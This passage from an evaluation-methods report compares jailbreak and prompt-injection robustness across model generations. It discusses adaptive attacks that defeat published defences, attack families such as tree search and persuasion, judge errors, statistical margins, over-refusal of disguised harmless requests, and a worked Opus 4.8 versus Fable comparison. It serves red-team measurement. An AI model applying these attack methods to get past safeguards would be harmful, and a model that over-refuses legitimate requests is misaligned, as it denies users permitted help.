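| Those that broke at least one of the two models | 50 | 80% | 40% | 2 |
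| Those that broke the predecessor | 40 | 100% | 25% | 4 |

If the filter keeps attacks that break either model, the gap between their failure rates grows from 2 percentage points to 40, but the predecessor still fails twice as often. If it keeps only attacks that break the predecessor, it also discards the ten that break only the successor, and the predecessor then fails four times as often. OpenAI's phrase "all our models" leaves it unclear whether the filter included GPT-5.2.

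GPT-5.2's two prompt-injection tests had a more basic weakness, because OpenAI drew the test examples from the same data it used for training. Both versions of GPT-5.2 scored close to the maximum. OpenAI acknowledged that the tests did not show how well the model would handle new attacks. It still called the models "strongly robust to known attacks", which is fair as long as readers notice that the claim covers only known attacks.

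When two models resist almost every attack, even a fair test reveals little about which is more robust. If they resist 997 and 995 of 1,000 attacks, the comparison rests on eight failures, and a few errors by the judge could reverse it. The same problem can arise with an automated attacker. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol failed against only about 0.05% of the direct attacks generated by GPT-Red, OpenAI's automated attacker.

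Old attack sets are still useful for checking that a successor has not lost a protection its predecessor had. A failure on a well-known jailbreak is a concern whatever the average score, but resisting these attacks is only weak evidence that the model will resist new ones.

### Twelve defences under adaptive attack

The clearest evidence that a good static score may mean little is an October 2025 study by Nasr and colleagues from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several universities and smaller organisations. They attacked 12 recently published defences with methods suited to each one. Most of the defences had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations, but in this study the rate rose above 90% for most of the 12.

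| Kind of defence | Number tested | Result under adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| Protective prompts | 3 | ASR above 95% for all three |
| Training on attacks | 3 | ASR of 96% for one; every attack succeeded against the other two |
| Filters that detect attacks | 4 | ASR above 90% for three and 71% for the fourth |
| Checks that rely on information hidden from the attacker | 2 | ASR of 76% for one, or 95% if the attacker knew its design; the attack bypassed the other in every case |

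Two of the protective prompts, both designed to stop injections, had attack success rates as low as 1% on a benchmark's static attacks. An automated search raised both rates above 95%. The same kinds of attack worked on models with and without protective prompts. Nasr and colleagues concluded that a carefully tuned prompt can block a fixed set of attacks without giving general protection. This is another reason to doubt a hardened model's score on the attacks used to tune its prompt.

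Training on attacks did no better. One trained model had an ASR of 2% on the static benchmark and 96% under the adaptive search. Nasr and colleagues compare this with earlier work on image recognition, where training on a fixed collection of attacks also failed to protect models against new ones. Generating new attacks against the model throughout its training did help there.

Nasr and colleagues warn that their results can't be used to rank the defences. They mostly followed the test procedure in each defence's original paper, so the benchmarks differed, and for each defence they picked the attack they thought most likely to succeed. The filter with an ASR of 71% may therefore be no better than a protective prompt with an ASR above 95%.

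When comparing two generations of a model, adapting the attack to each one is fair if both attackers start with the same methods and budget. If one model faces a persuasive human and the other an automated search, the difference in attack success rate includes the difference between the attackers. If adaptive attacks succeed on nearly every goal against both models, the test shows that neither is robust but cannot identify the weaker one.

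### An attacker with unlimited time

Nasr and colleagues assume an attacker with a great deal of computing power because they want to know whether a defence works at all. They leave the question of how hard the defence is to break for later research. Computer security has a long tradition of assuming a strong attacker who knows how the system works.

But not every user faces such an attacker. A shop's chatbot may mostly meet bored customers who paste in a jailbreak they found online. Even if a determined specialist can break both models every time, the shop benefits from a successor that stops twice as many copied attacks. Nasr and colleagues accept that filters can block some unsophisticated or opportunistic attacks and are useful in a broader defence. For this shop, a recent collection of publicly available jailbreaks may be a better test than an expensive search.

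The argument has limits. Nasr and colleagues would not call a defence truly secure if a cluster of ordinary graphics processors can break it in 24 hours. Such a cluster is far out of a bored customer's reach, but a criminal group could afford one. Only one person has to pay for the search. If the attack it finds works for many requests and its author posts it online, everyone else can use it for free, including shop customers without the specialist skill needed to develop it.

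A reasonable compromise is to run the adaptive attacker on both models with several call budgets and report each result. If the successor holds up better than its predecessor at 20 calls but is equally weak at 10,000, the shop has a reason to upgrade, while an operator that expects determined attackers does not.

### When another attack reverses the order

In SPLX's tests, GPT-4o beat GPT-5 with every kind of system prompt. But GPT-5 beat GPT-4o when Polyakov and Kuznetsov (2026), in *Involuntary In-Context Learning*, tested a single family of jailbreaks on ten OpenAI models in April 2026. The results for five of those models follow.

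| Model | Attempts | Successful attempts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 161 | 14.3% |
| GPT-5 | 175 | 0% |
| GPT-5.1 | 167 | 4.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 170 | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 172 | 1.7% |

Newer models were not always more robust. GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 resisted every attempt, but the models that followed them did not. Robustness improves with each newer model only among GPT-4o, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.4. GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 differ by only three successful attacks, which may be due to chance. GPT-4o is much more clearly the least robust, with 23 successful attacks against it.

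Polyakov and Kuznetsov, who work for the security company Adversa AI, developed their attack on GPT-5.4 alone. That should have favoured the older models, but GPT-4o still did far worse than GPT-5.4, so this choice cannot explain their ranking.

The size of the difference is less certain. The survey used only five harmful requests. At least one attempt succeeded for each of the five against GPT-4o and for three of them against GPT-5.4, a much smaller gap than 14.3% versus 1.7%. In a separate test with 20 other requests, the same family of attacks succeeded in 24.0% of attempts against GPT-5.4. The 1.7% is therefore not a reliable estimate of the model's general vulnerability to this attack.

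The result doesn't prove SPLX wrong, either, because GPT-4o could do better across SPLX's much broader collection of tests and still be especially vulnerable to this one family of attacks. Neither test justifies calling one model more robust without naming the attacks.

Using conversations instead of single messages can also change how models compare. Cisco ran the same 2,006 single-message attacks on each of 15 commercial models, then attacked them in conversations where the attacker could adapt to the answers. The first two rows below compare a predecessor with a later model from the same developer. The other two models come from different companies.

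| Model | ASR, single messages | ASR, conversations |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 4.74% | 23.50% |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.74% | 24.68% |
| Google's Gemini 3 Pro | 18.10% | 73.35% |
| Amazon's Nova 2 Lite | 34.05% | 7.89% |

Gemini 3 Pro looked about twice as robust as Nova 2 Lite against single messages, but attacks in conversation succeeded against it nine times as often. Cisco chose its prompts partly for their high success rates, which may have affected the measured success rates and perhaps the models' ranking as well.

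For the two OpenAI models, the change is smaller. GPT-5.4 was clearly better than GPT-5.2 against single messages. It was about one point worse in conversations, but with only a few hundred attacks per model, that difference could easily be chance. An attacker limited to one message would do better to target GPT-5.2, while one who can continue the conversation would have little reason to prefer either model.

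## Counting successes: judges, refusals and statistical error

The one-point gap between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 in Cisco's conversations could be due to chance, or to a judge that misclassified one model's answers slightly more often than the other's. Running more attacks reduces the error from chance but not the error from the judge.

### How a judge's mistakes enter the rate

An automated judge takes the harmful request and the model's response and returns a verdict, or a score that the tester turns into a verdict by choosing a cut-off. To find out how far to trust it, people who know the success criteria label a sample of responses by hand. Two rates then describe how the judge performs on a given model:

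- **True positive rate (TPR):** the share of real successes that the judge counts as successes.
- **False positive rate (FPR):** the share of real failures that the judge wrongly counts as successes.

Let a be the true success rate, the share of responses that really meet the success criteria. The judge can count a success in two ways. It can recognise a real one, which happens in a share TPR × a of all responses, or it can mistake a failure for one, which happens in a share FPR × (1 − a). Averaged over many repetitions, the measured rate is the sum of the two:

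expected ASR = TPR × a + FPR × (1 − a).

Chouldechova and colleagues use this formula to show how two equally robust models can appear to differ. In their example, attacks actually succeed 50% of the time against each model, and the judge correctly labels 80% of each model's responses. The error rates below reproduce their result.

| | TPR | FPR | Judge's accuracy | Expected ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
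| Model A | 0.76 | 0.16 | 80% | 0.38 + 0.08 = 46% |
| Model B | 0.90 | 0.30 | 80% | 0.45 + 0.15 = 60% |

The judge misses more real successes on model A and counts more failed attacks as successes on model B. Its overall accuracy is the same for both, so a tester who checked only accuracy would miss the problem and report a 14-point difference that does not exist. The tester therefore has to measure both error rates separately for each model.

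False alarms distort the comparison most when attacks rarely succeed. Suppose the judge has a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 5% on both models, and the true attack success rate is 2% for the predecessor and 1% for the successor. The expected ASRs are then 6.7% and 5.9%, so the successor looks only slightly better even though attacks on it succeed half as often. A model that resisted every attack would still have an expected ASR of 5%.

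A tester who knows the error rates can solve the formula for the true success rate: a = (ASR − FPR) / (TPR − FPR). The correction is reliable only if the estimates of those error rates are accurate. If the judge marked 5 of 100 hand-labelled failures as successes, the true FPR could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 11%, which is far too wide a range to recover a success rate of 2%.

Real judges make more errors on some models than on others. Chouldechova and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which two judges, a fixed rule and GPT-4, often mistook a safe behaviour peculiar to Claude 2.1 for a harmful one, but rarely made this mistake on other models.

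*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), the largest such check covered here, compares four automated judges with 6,642 human labels. The labelled responses came from four open-weight models under five kinds of attack. On a sample balanced so that guessing would be right half the time, one judge correctly classified 45% of Llama 3.1 8B's responses to plain harmful requests and 58% of those from a larger Gemma 3 model.

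The title overstates the problem somewhat, because the labellers saw only responses that another judge had already flagged as harmful. The sample leaves out the many plain refusals, which are easy to judge, so accuracy over a whole test would be higher. Still, by the paper's counts, most of the flags were false alarms, since people judged only 1,437 of the 6,642 flagged responses to be harmful.

Repeated attempts make false alarms a bigger problem, because each attempt is another chance for one. With an FPR of 1% and 100 independent attempts per goal, the judge would report at least one success on 63% of goals even if the model never failed. In one comparison in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, the attack that makes random letter changes had the highest ASR before correction for false alarms and the lowest afterwards. The paper recommends collecting several flagged responses per goal instead of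 stopping at the first. If there are few enough flagged responses, a person can read them.

Adding judges has limited benefit because even a panel of five can share a mistake. On some requests, the judges agreed almost unanimously and were still wrong.

### When the newer model answers in part

Comparisons between generations are especially prone to this bias, because developers have changed what a safe answer looks like. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) describes the change at OpenAI. The company had trained its earlier reasoning model o3 to decide whether a request was acceptable and then either answer in full or refuse. It trained GPT-5 to choose among three responses: a full answer, a general answer that leaves out dangerous detail, or a refusal that explains itself and suggests alternatives. In the final stage of training, a response's reward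 was its safety score multiplied by its helpfulness score, so a dangerous answer received no reward however helpful it was, and a curt refusal received little.

Other developers and researchers have made similar changes. *ALTSTEER* (2026) describes a growing body of work that replaces bare refusals with explanations and safer alternatives.

A judge can easily classify "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that," but has much more trouble with a four-paragraph answer that discusses the topic, names the relevant safety standards and withholds the quantities. A rule that searches for refusal phrases may count that answer as a successful attack, and a language-model judge can make the same mistake. *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability* (Angell, Brinkmann and He, 2025) found that weaker judges often counted any non-refusal as a success, even when it contained nothing harmful.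 If the successor gives more of these answers than its predecessor, it will have a higher false positive rate and look less robust than it is.

Human labellers can disagree about these answers too. On the five-level scale in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, a level 2 response counts as safe and seems to engage but redirects the user or gives incomplete information. A level 3 response counts as harmful and gives some relevant information with caveats or incomplete instructions. Many of GPT-5's general answers would fall near the boundary between these levels. On OpenAI's scale, by contrast, a safe response can "partially address" a request and is rated as fairly helpful.

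The tester should therefore decide before the test how to treat partial answers, and base the rule on what the attacker gains. The hand-labelled sample should include refusals and partial answers from both models. Labelling only the predecessor's responses, perhaps because they are left over from an earlier report, would miss the new model's partial answers, which cause the scoring problem.

### Resisting an attack and answering less

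Resistance is the ability to withhold harmful help from someone who has disguised the request. Refusal is one way to withhold it, but a model can refuse more often without getting better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. These invented results show the difference between resistance and frequent refusal.

| | Predecessor | Successor A | Successor B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disguised harmful requests that succeeded | 20% | 10% | 10% |
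| Disguised harmless requests refused | 8% | 40% | 8% |
| Plain harmless requests refused | 3% | 3% | 3% |

Both successors halve the ASR, but only Successor B does so without refusing more legitimate users, so it resists attacks better. Successor A has mostly learned to refuse any disguised request. The usual over-refusal test doesn't reveal this difference because its harmless requests are in plain text. The false-refusal rate reported beside each model's ASR should therefore be measured on harmless requests with the same disguises and settings as the harmful ones.

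A third measure identifies models that avoid refusing but say nothing useful. Yuan and colleagues rate the helpfulness of safe responses only, from 1 for a bare refusal to 4 for a full answer. They also trained two otherwise matching models, one to refuse and one to give safe partial answers. On malicious prompts, the two were about equally safe, but the partial-answer model scored more than one point higher for helpfulness. In a blind comparison on about 2,000 prompts, outside reviewers rated 90% of the partial-answer model's responses safe, compared with 87% of the refusal model's. They judged the partial-answer model more helpful in 53% of cases and less helpful in 30%.

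It helps to log each response as one of five outcomes: a harmful answer, a safe partial answer, a refusal, an irrelevant or garbled answer, or a technical failure. Evaluators need these labels to compute an ASR among answered requests alone or to find out why an ASR fell, since a successor whose harmful answers have turned into timeouts will have a lower ASR without being more robust.

### The same attack, run ten times

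ASR can vary between runs even with a perfect judge, because the model's responses vary. Angell and colleagues tested 20 open-weight models on 10,329 jailbreak prompts and collected ten responses to each. A judge scored every response from 0 (safe or irrelevant) to 1 (fully harmful and helpful). For most prompts the ten scores were identical, but for nearly one in five they spanned the full range from 0 to 1.

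A tester who collected a single response to one of those prompts would record a success or a failure largely by luck. Some of the spread may come from the judge, which is itself a language model, rather than from the models being tested. The effect of luck partly averages out over thousands of prompts, but it matters much more in a test with 40 scenarios, or when someone points to a single attack that "no longer works" on the successor.

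Asking for more responses helps up to a point. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, divides the uncertainty in an average score into two parts. One comes from which questions happened to be in the test, and the other from randomness in the answers. Extra responses reduce only the second. In his example, where questions range evenly from impossible to certain, two responses per question cut the total variance by a third and four cut it by half, but no number of responses can cut it by more than two-thirds. After a handful of responses per attack, the money is better spent on new harmful requests. (This concerns the single-attempt rate. A within-K rate needs its K attempts in any case.)

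Setting the temperature to zero would make the answers more repeatable, though not always identical. Angell and colleagues note that two versions of GPT-4 still varied at that setting. Miller advises against it unless the tester wants to study the model at that temperature, because it alters the model's behaviour and can shift the average. It can also increase the uncertainty that comes from the choice of questions, since each question then tends to produce either all successes or all failures.

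A simple precaution is to run the predecessor twice and compare the results. According to *evalci* (2026), which describes a free program for such calculations, two runs of one model can differ by more than the published gap between two models. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) includes this check in its method. If the predecessor's two scores differ by three points, a three-point lead for the successor is weak evidence that the successor is more robust.

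### The margin on a difference

Suppose a tester runs n₁ independent trials on one model and n₂ on the other, and measures success rates of p₁ and p₂. The usual 95% margin of error on the difference is

1.96 × √[p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂].

If the difference is smaller than the margin, the interval around it includes zero, and the test has not established which rate is higher.

SPLX scored GPT-5 at 57 with the basic prompt and 55 with the hardened one. These are weighted scores, but if they were pass rates over 1,000 independent trials each, the margin of error on the difference would be about 4.4 points. The change could then be anything from a loss of 6.4 points to a gain of 2.4, so the scores would not show that hardening made GPT-5 worse. Reducing the margin to 2 points would take about 4,700 trials per prompt.

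GPT-4o's 97 and GPT-5's 55, by contrast, differ by 42 points, with a margin of about 3 under the same assumption, so chance is not a plausible explanation. The margin accounts only for chance, and SPLX's choice of attacks, prompts and judge could still account for part of the gap.

Published percentages often come without the number of trials. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that the attack success rate within 15 attempts in a Gray Swan test fell from 5.5% for Opus 4.8 to 2.0% for Opus 5. If each model was tested on 200 independent scenarios, the 95% margin of error on that 3.5-point drop would be 3.7 points, slightly more than the drop. With 1,000 scenarios per model, the margin would be 1.7 points, and the improvement would be clear.

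The formula, which the central limit theorem (CLT) justifies for large samples, also understates the uncertainty in small tests. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) simulated thousands of tests with known true rates. For a single model with 100 questions, the formula's 95% intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. The paper recommends other methods for tests with fewer than a few hundred trials, such as the Wilson interval for a single rate, which common statistical software includes.

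### Shared attacks and related prompts

The margin above is calculated as if the two sets of trials were unrelated. In a matched comparison, both models usually face the same attacks, and a tester can use that to get a more precise answer from the same data. Only attacks that break one model but not the other give information about which is more robust.

Take 1,000 attacks, of which 100 break the predecessor and 80 break the successor. The ordinary margin is 2.5 points, so the 2-point difference is not established. Now suppose the log shows that 70 attacks broke both models. That leaves b = 30 that broke only the predecessor and c = 10 that broke only the successor. The paired margin is

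1.96 × √[b + c − (b − c)²/n] / n,

which comes to 1.2 points, and the improvement is now clear. Another way to see it is to treat the 40 attacks that separate the models as coin tosses. If the models were equally robust, a split at least as uneven as 30 to 10 would occur about once in 450 tests. McNemar's test, which most statistical packages include, does this calculation.

Pairing helps more when more of the same attacks break both models. If only 10 attacks had broken both, the paired margin would have been 2.5 points, no better than the ordinary one. Two generations from one developer probably share many weaknesses, so pairing should usually help. It requires the result of each attack on each model, so outsiders who have only the two overall percentages cannot do it. If an adaptive attacker wrote different attacks for each model, the tester can still pair the results by goal. *Statistical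 Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) extends the paired method to three or more models.

Related prompts cause the opposite problem by making a result look more precise than it is. The invented test near the start put 40 requests into five disguises each and found 36 successes in 200 against the predecessor and 18 against the successor. With 200 independent attacks per model, the 9-point difference would have a margin of 6.6 points. But the five versions of one request are not independent. If they always succeeded or failed together, there would be only 40 trials per model and the margin would be 14.8 points. The actual margin is somewhere between these two figures, so the difference may or may not be significant.

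Miller gives the correction, known as a clustered standard error. For each attack, the tester takes the difference between the two models' results and subtracts the average difference. The tester then adds up these deviations within each request, squares each total, sums the squares, takes the square root and divides by the number of attacks. Multiplying the result by 1.96 gives the margin of error. A simpler method is to resample whole requests, with all their variants, at random many times and measure how much the average difference varies.

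The correction can be large. On one reading test with many questions about each passage, Miller found that the clustered standard error was three times the naive one, while on another it was only 10% larger. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* cites a 2026 finding that the standard errors in typical language-model evaluations are 40% to 60% too small. If so, the correct margins of error would be roughly 1.7 to 2.5 times as wide as the published ones.

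### No successes at all

When no attack succeeds, the ordinary formula gives a margin of error of zero, as if it were certain that none ever could. Bowyer and colleagues single this out as one of the formula's clearest failures. A better upper bound is the highest true success rate, p, that would still leave a 5% chance of seeing no successes. The chance that n independent attacks all fail is (1 − p)^n, and setting this to 5% gives p ≈ 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three.

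The Decoder reports that no attack on Opus 5 succeeded in 129 browser scenarios. If these were independent trials, the 95% upper bound on the attack success rate is 3/129, or about 2.3%. A two-sided Wilson interval gives a slightly higher bound of 2.9%. Where a test makes several attempts in each scenario, attempts on the same web page are closely related and can't be counted as independent trials. Counting ten per scenario would give 1,290 trials and a bound of 0.23%, far lower than the data support.

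Even a perfect score for Opus 5 may not establish an improvement over Opus 4.8. With safeguards on, attacks succeeded against Opus 4.8 in five of 129 browser environments (3.9%). If Opus 5 faced the same environments under the same settings, the two models' results differed in only those five, all in favour of Opus 5. If the models were equally robust, all five would favour the same model by chance about one time in 16, or 6%, so the evidence points towards Opus 5 but falls short of the usual 5% standard.

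The bound also applies only to attacks like those sampled. It accounts for chance in drawing these 129 scenarios from a larger collection of similar ones. A new technique would fall outside that collection, so an attacker using one could succeed every time without contradicting the result. The Decoder's headline, that Opus 5 "may have solved" browser-based injection, therefore goes well beyond what the result supports.

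### Equal rates, unequal harm

Two models can have the same true ASR and still differ in how harmful their failures are. Yuan and colleagues used a language model to grade the severity of unsafe answers to 620 prompts related to biological risk. It rated 42.7% of o3's unsafe answers as moderately or highly harmful, against 14.7% of GPT-5's. If both models had given unsafe answers to 10% of the prompts, about 4.3% of o3's responses and 1.5% of GPT-5's would have been moderately or highly harmful. These are the developer's own results, and the prompts were not jailbreaks, so successful attacks might not show the same pattern.

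Greater ability has the opposite effect. A jailbreak often makes a model worse at its task, because the model has to decode a cipher or keep up a role while it works on the answer. In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (May 2026), Zhu, Wang and colleagues at Anthropic applied 28 jailbreaks to five sets of biology questions and measured how much accuracy five Claude models lost. For each jailbreak they kept the best result from ten ways of phrasing the task, as a determined attacker would. Haiku 4.5, the least capable model, lost an average of 33.1% of its normal accuracy (20.4 percentage points), while Opus 4.6, reasoning at its maximum setting, lost 7.7% (7.1 points).

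Suppose, using round numbers close to these, that a predecessor normally answers 60% of difficult questions correctly and loses a third of that accuracy when jailbroken, leaving it at 40%. Its successor normally answers 90% correctly and loses 8% of that accuracy, leaving it at about 83%. If one in ten attacks succeeds against each model, the attacker gets a correct answer from 4% of attempts on the predecessor and 8.3% on the successor. The successor's ASR would have to be less than half the predecessor's to leave the attacker no better off.

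The questions in the Anthropic study were harmless, and Zhu and colleagues assume that the accuracy losses would be similar on dangerous ones. They tested a single family of models and measured the loss separately from how often each jailbreak gets past a model's defences. Most of the 28 jailbreaks do not defeat the filters Anthropic currently uses, but the strongest automated attack evaded them on 92% to 100% of 25 harmful biology prompts and reduced Opus 4.6's accuracy by only about 2%.

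Jailbreaks still reduce performance more on harder tasks. Across all the models, accuracy fell by 21.8% of its normal level on the questions that needed the most reasoning, compared with 12.0% on those that mostly needed recall. In a preliminary trial of a longer task with tools, a version of Opus 4.6 without safety training lost 40% on average under a selection of the jailbreaks. Testers concerned about such tasks should measure the loss on them directly, because results from multiple-choice questions could make a jailbroken successor look more useful to an attacker than it is.

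## A worked comparison: Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1

AI4I's *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* shows how attackers, filters and judges can combine to produce a ranking. The first version compared Anthropic's Opus 4.8 and Fable 5. A September 2026 revision added the newly released Fable 5.1 and replaced the panel of judges. On the attacks that all three models faced, Fable 5.1 did worst. AI4I published enough detail for an outsider to check how much of that result comes from the model.

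### The design

The study's 7,826 harmful requests fall into ten categories and 55 subcategories. An attacker model, with its own tendency to refuse stripped out, disguised the requests in three of the four attack families:

- **Tree search:** the attacker writes several versions of a request, drops the weak ones and develops the most promising, guided by scores of the target's replies.
- **Iterative refinement:** the attacker reads the target's last refusal and rewrites the request, for up to 12 rounds.
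- **Persuasion:** the attacker rewrites the request once, using techniques such as an appeal to authority, without seeing any reply from the target.
- **Static disguises:** software applies six fixed transformations, such as encoding the request or splitting it into pieces.

During an attack, a scorer model rates the target's replies, and the search methods use the ratings to decide what to try next. Five judge models then review the attempts the scorer flagged. An attempt counts as a success only if at least four judges classify the reply as harmful.

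The first version of the study had three judges and required two votes. One judge approved 99% to 100% of what it was given, so a single vote from either of the others was enough. With the new panel, the ASR for tree search fell from 11.51% to 8.52% against Opus 4.8 and from 6.10% to 5.02% against Fable 5.

Only tree search and persuasion were used against all three models. A software fault stopped iterative refinement partway through testing on Fable 5, and AI4I dropped it for Fable 5.1 because of the cost.

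| Attack family | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree search | 667 of 7,826 (8.52%) | 393 of 7,826 (5.02%) | 685 of 7,826 (8.75%) |
| Persuasion | 235 of 7,826 (3.00%) | 33 of 7,826 (0.42%) | 597 of 7,826 (7.63%) |
| Tree search and persuasion together | 902 of 15,652 (5.76%) | 426 of 15,652 (2.72%) | 1,282 of 15,652 (8.19%) |
| Iterative refinement | 333 of 4,346 (7.66%) | 177 of 3,766 (4.70%) | Not run |
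| Static disguises | 80 of 46,956 (0.17%) | 17 of 46,956 (0.04%) | Not run |
| All successes | 1,315 | 620 | 1,282 |

In the bottom row, Fable 5.1 faced only half as many attack families as Opus 4.8, so its slight apparent lead is misleading. AI4I warns against this comparison and bases its ranking on the matched row, which covers tree search and persuasion together.

### The matched result, split by family

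In the matched row, Fable 5 has an ASR of 2.72%, Opus 4.8 has 5.76% and Fable 5.1 has 8.19%. The gap of 5.5 percentage points between the two Fable models is too large to be explained by chance. The margin of error is about 0.5 points if all attempts are independent, or 0.7 if the two attempts at each request always succeed or fail together.

The two families contribute very differently. Under tree search, Fable 5.1 and Opus 4.8 are level, since the 0.23 points between them are well inside a margin of about 0.9. Persuasion separates all three models, and Fable 5.1's ASR is about 18 times Fable 5's. (AI4I's text says 16 times, but 7.63% divided by 0.42% is about 18.)

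A tree search can send a couple of dozen prompts for a single request, while persuasion sends one rewrite. For an attacker who pays per call, persuasion would therefore be much better value against Fable 5.1, even though tree search has a slightly higher ASR.

Just over half of the successful tree searches against each Fable model worked at the first step, before the attacker had seen any reply. AI4I concludes that extra computation does little to help an attacker, but its searches stopped after three steps, so they can't show what a much longer search would find.

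The 8.19% is an average of two rates, not the share of requests that an attacker could get answered by trying both methods. For Fable 5.1, that share is between 8.75%, if persuasion worked only on requests where tree search also worked, and 16.4%, if the two never worked on the same request. For Opus 4.8, the range is 8.5% to 11.5%. Because the ranges overlap, the totals do not establish which model is weaker against someone who tries both. AI4I could calculate the exact shares from its logs.

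### Different models fail on different requests

The overall rates also depend on the mix of requests, because some categories are several times larger than others. If the ten categories are weighted equally, the matched rates become about 2.5% for Fable 5, 5.6% for Opus 4.8 and 7.3% for Fable 5.1, so the mix does not explain the order of the models.

The ranking of the three models varies by category of request, which matters to an operator worried about one kind of harm. On cybersecurity requests, the matched ASR is 9.24% for Opus 4.8, 1.17% for Fable 5.1 and 0.28% for Fable 5. On criminal and economic requests, Fable 5.1 is the weakest, at 13.52%. Its worst subcategory is psychological manipulation, where 45.6% of attempts succeeded. Fable 5 is the most robust overall but has the highest rate of the three on misinformation, at 21.7%.

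Child safety seems to move in the opposite direction from the overall result. Under tree search, successes fell from 76 against Fable 5 (10.2% of requests in that category) to 41 against Fable 5.1 (5.5%). AI4I takes this as evidence that targeted repairs work, and in places says the exposure more than halved, though the drop is 46%.

Under persuasion, however, successes on child-safety requests rose from 1 against Fable 5 to 34 against Fable 5.1. Across both attack families, there were 77 successes against Fable 5 and 75 against Fable 5.1. The newer model is therefore less robust on child safety against persuasion, more robust against the other family, and only slightly more robust overall.

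### Counting only the attempts that drew a reply

Fable 5 often returned an empty reply. Opus 4.8 gave a non-empty reply to 91.0% of the matched attempts, Fable 5.1 to 76.4% and Fable 5 to 56.1%. An empty reply cannot be harmful, so AI4I also calculated each ASR among only the attempts that got a non-empty reply, which is called conditioning.

| | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
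| Tree search, all attempts | 8.52% | 5.02% | 8.75% |
| Tree search, answered attempts | 10.13% | 9.74% | 12.07% |
| Persuasion, all attempts | 3.00% | 0.42% | 7.63% |
| Persuasion, answered attempts | 3.07% | 0.69% | 9.50% |

The ASR over all attempts is the share answered multiplied by the ASR among answered attempts, so the change from Fable 5 to Fable 5.1 can be split into two factors. Under tree search, the ASR rose by a factor of 1.74. Fable 5.1 answered about 1.4 times as often, and its answers were about 1.24 times as likely to be harmful. Under persuasion, it answered about 1.3 times as often, but its answers were nearly 14 times as likely to be harmful.

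AI4I concludes that Fable 5's advantage under tree search comes largely from declining to engage, while the persuasion gap reflects a real difference in robustness. The tree-search figures fit the first claim well when Fable 5 is compared with Opus 4.8, since the two models have almost the same ASR among answered attempts. They fit less well when it is compared with Fable 5.1, because a gap of 2.3 points remains and is unlikely to be due to chance.

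Conditioning on answered prompts can mislead, though, because each model's rate covers a different set of prompts. AI4I describes the persuasion gap as a difference among prompts that all three models answered, but it calculated each model's rate over the prompts that model answered. Suppose two models each face 500 obvious attacks and 500 well-disguised ones, and behave identically except that model Q returns nothing when an attack is obvious.

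| | Model P | Model Q |
|---|---|---|
| Successes among 500 obvious attacks | 10 | 0 (no replies) |
| Successes among 500 well-disguised attacks | 100 | 100 |
| ASR, all attacks | 11% | 10% |
| ASR, answered attacks | 11% | 20% |

Model Q gives harmful help less often than model P, yet its ASR among answered attacks is almost twice as high. This is because the calculation excludes the 500 attacks that Q didn't answer, nearly all of which would have failed anyway.

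The form of a refusal also affects ASR among answered attempts, because AI4I's analysis counts "I can't help with that" as an answer but excludes empty replies. If Fable 5 had written a refusal instead of each empty reply, this rate would have been 5.02% under tree search instead of 9.74%, even though the same number of attacks would have succeeded.

An empty response may come from a safety classifier rather than the model. According to Anthropic's developer guide *Refusals and fallback*, these classifiers screen requests to both Fable models, and a request they block before any output comes back with empty content. The guide does not list Opus 4.8 among the models with these classifiers. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that flagged prompts never reached Fable 5, and that outside testers using the API got no answer unless they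 had set up a fallback model.

AI4I reached the models through an intermediary's API, so many of Fable 5's empty replies were probably filter blocks. Filter blocks can't explain every empty reply, since Opus 4.8 also returned some. Where a filter did stop the prompt, nobody knows whether the model would have complied, and conditioning can't determine this.

Looser filters may also help explain why Fable 5.1 answered more often. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* tells programmers to expect about 60% fewer interruptions from the cybersecurity filters than Fable 5 originally had. That change alone probably doesn't explain the increase, because cybersecurity requests make up about 9% of AI4I's list, while the share of attempts that got a reply rose by 20 points. Either the cybersecurity filters had also been blocking many requests from other categories, or something else changed too.

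A fairer analysis would compare two models only on requests that both answered. Those requests would still be unusual, but they would be the same for both models.

### How many judges must agree

AI4I kept each judge's vote and could therefore recalculate the matched result for every possible threshold.

| Model | 1 vote needed | 2 votes | 3 votes | 4 votes (main results) | All 5 votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
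| Fable 5 | 4.45% | 4.13% | 3.53% | 2.72% | 0.82% |
| Opus 4.8 | 10.39% | 9.91% | 8.68% | 5.76% | 1.37% |
| Fable 5.1 | 9.91% | 9.75% | 9.35% | 8.19% | 4.11% |

Fable 5 is the most robust model under every rule. Opus 4.8 has the highest ASR when one or two votes are enough, but the gap between it and Fable 5.1 is small enough to be chance, so the two are better described as about equal under those rules. Fable 5.1 has the highest ASR when three or more votes are required. Any claim that Fable 5.1 is less robust than Opus 4.8 should therefore state the rule used.

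The order changes because the judges disagreed more about Opus 4.8's replies. Of the attempts that at least one judge counted as a success, all five did so for 13% with Opus 4.8, 18% with Fable 5 and 41% with Fable 5.1. AI4I says that moving from four votes to five cuts every model's rate by a similar factor, but in its table the rate falls by about three-quarters for Opus 4.8 and about half for Fable 5.1.

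The votes fit two explanations. Fable 5.1's harmful answers may be more plainly harmful, while Opus 4.8 gives more partial answers that divide the judges. Or a better attacker may have got fuller answers from Fable 5.1.

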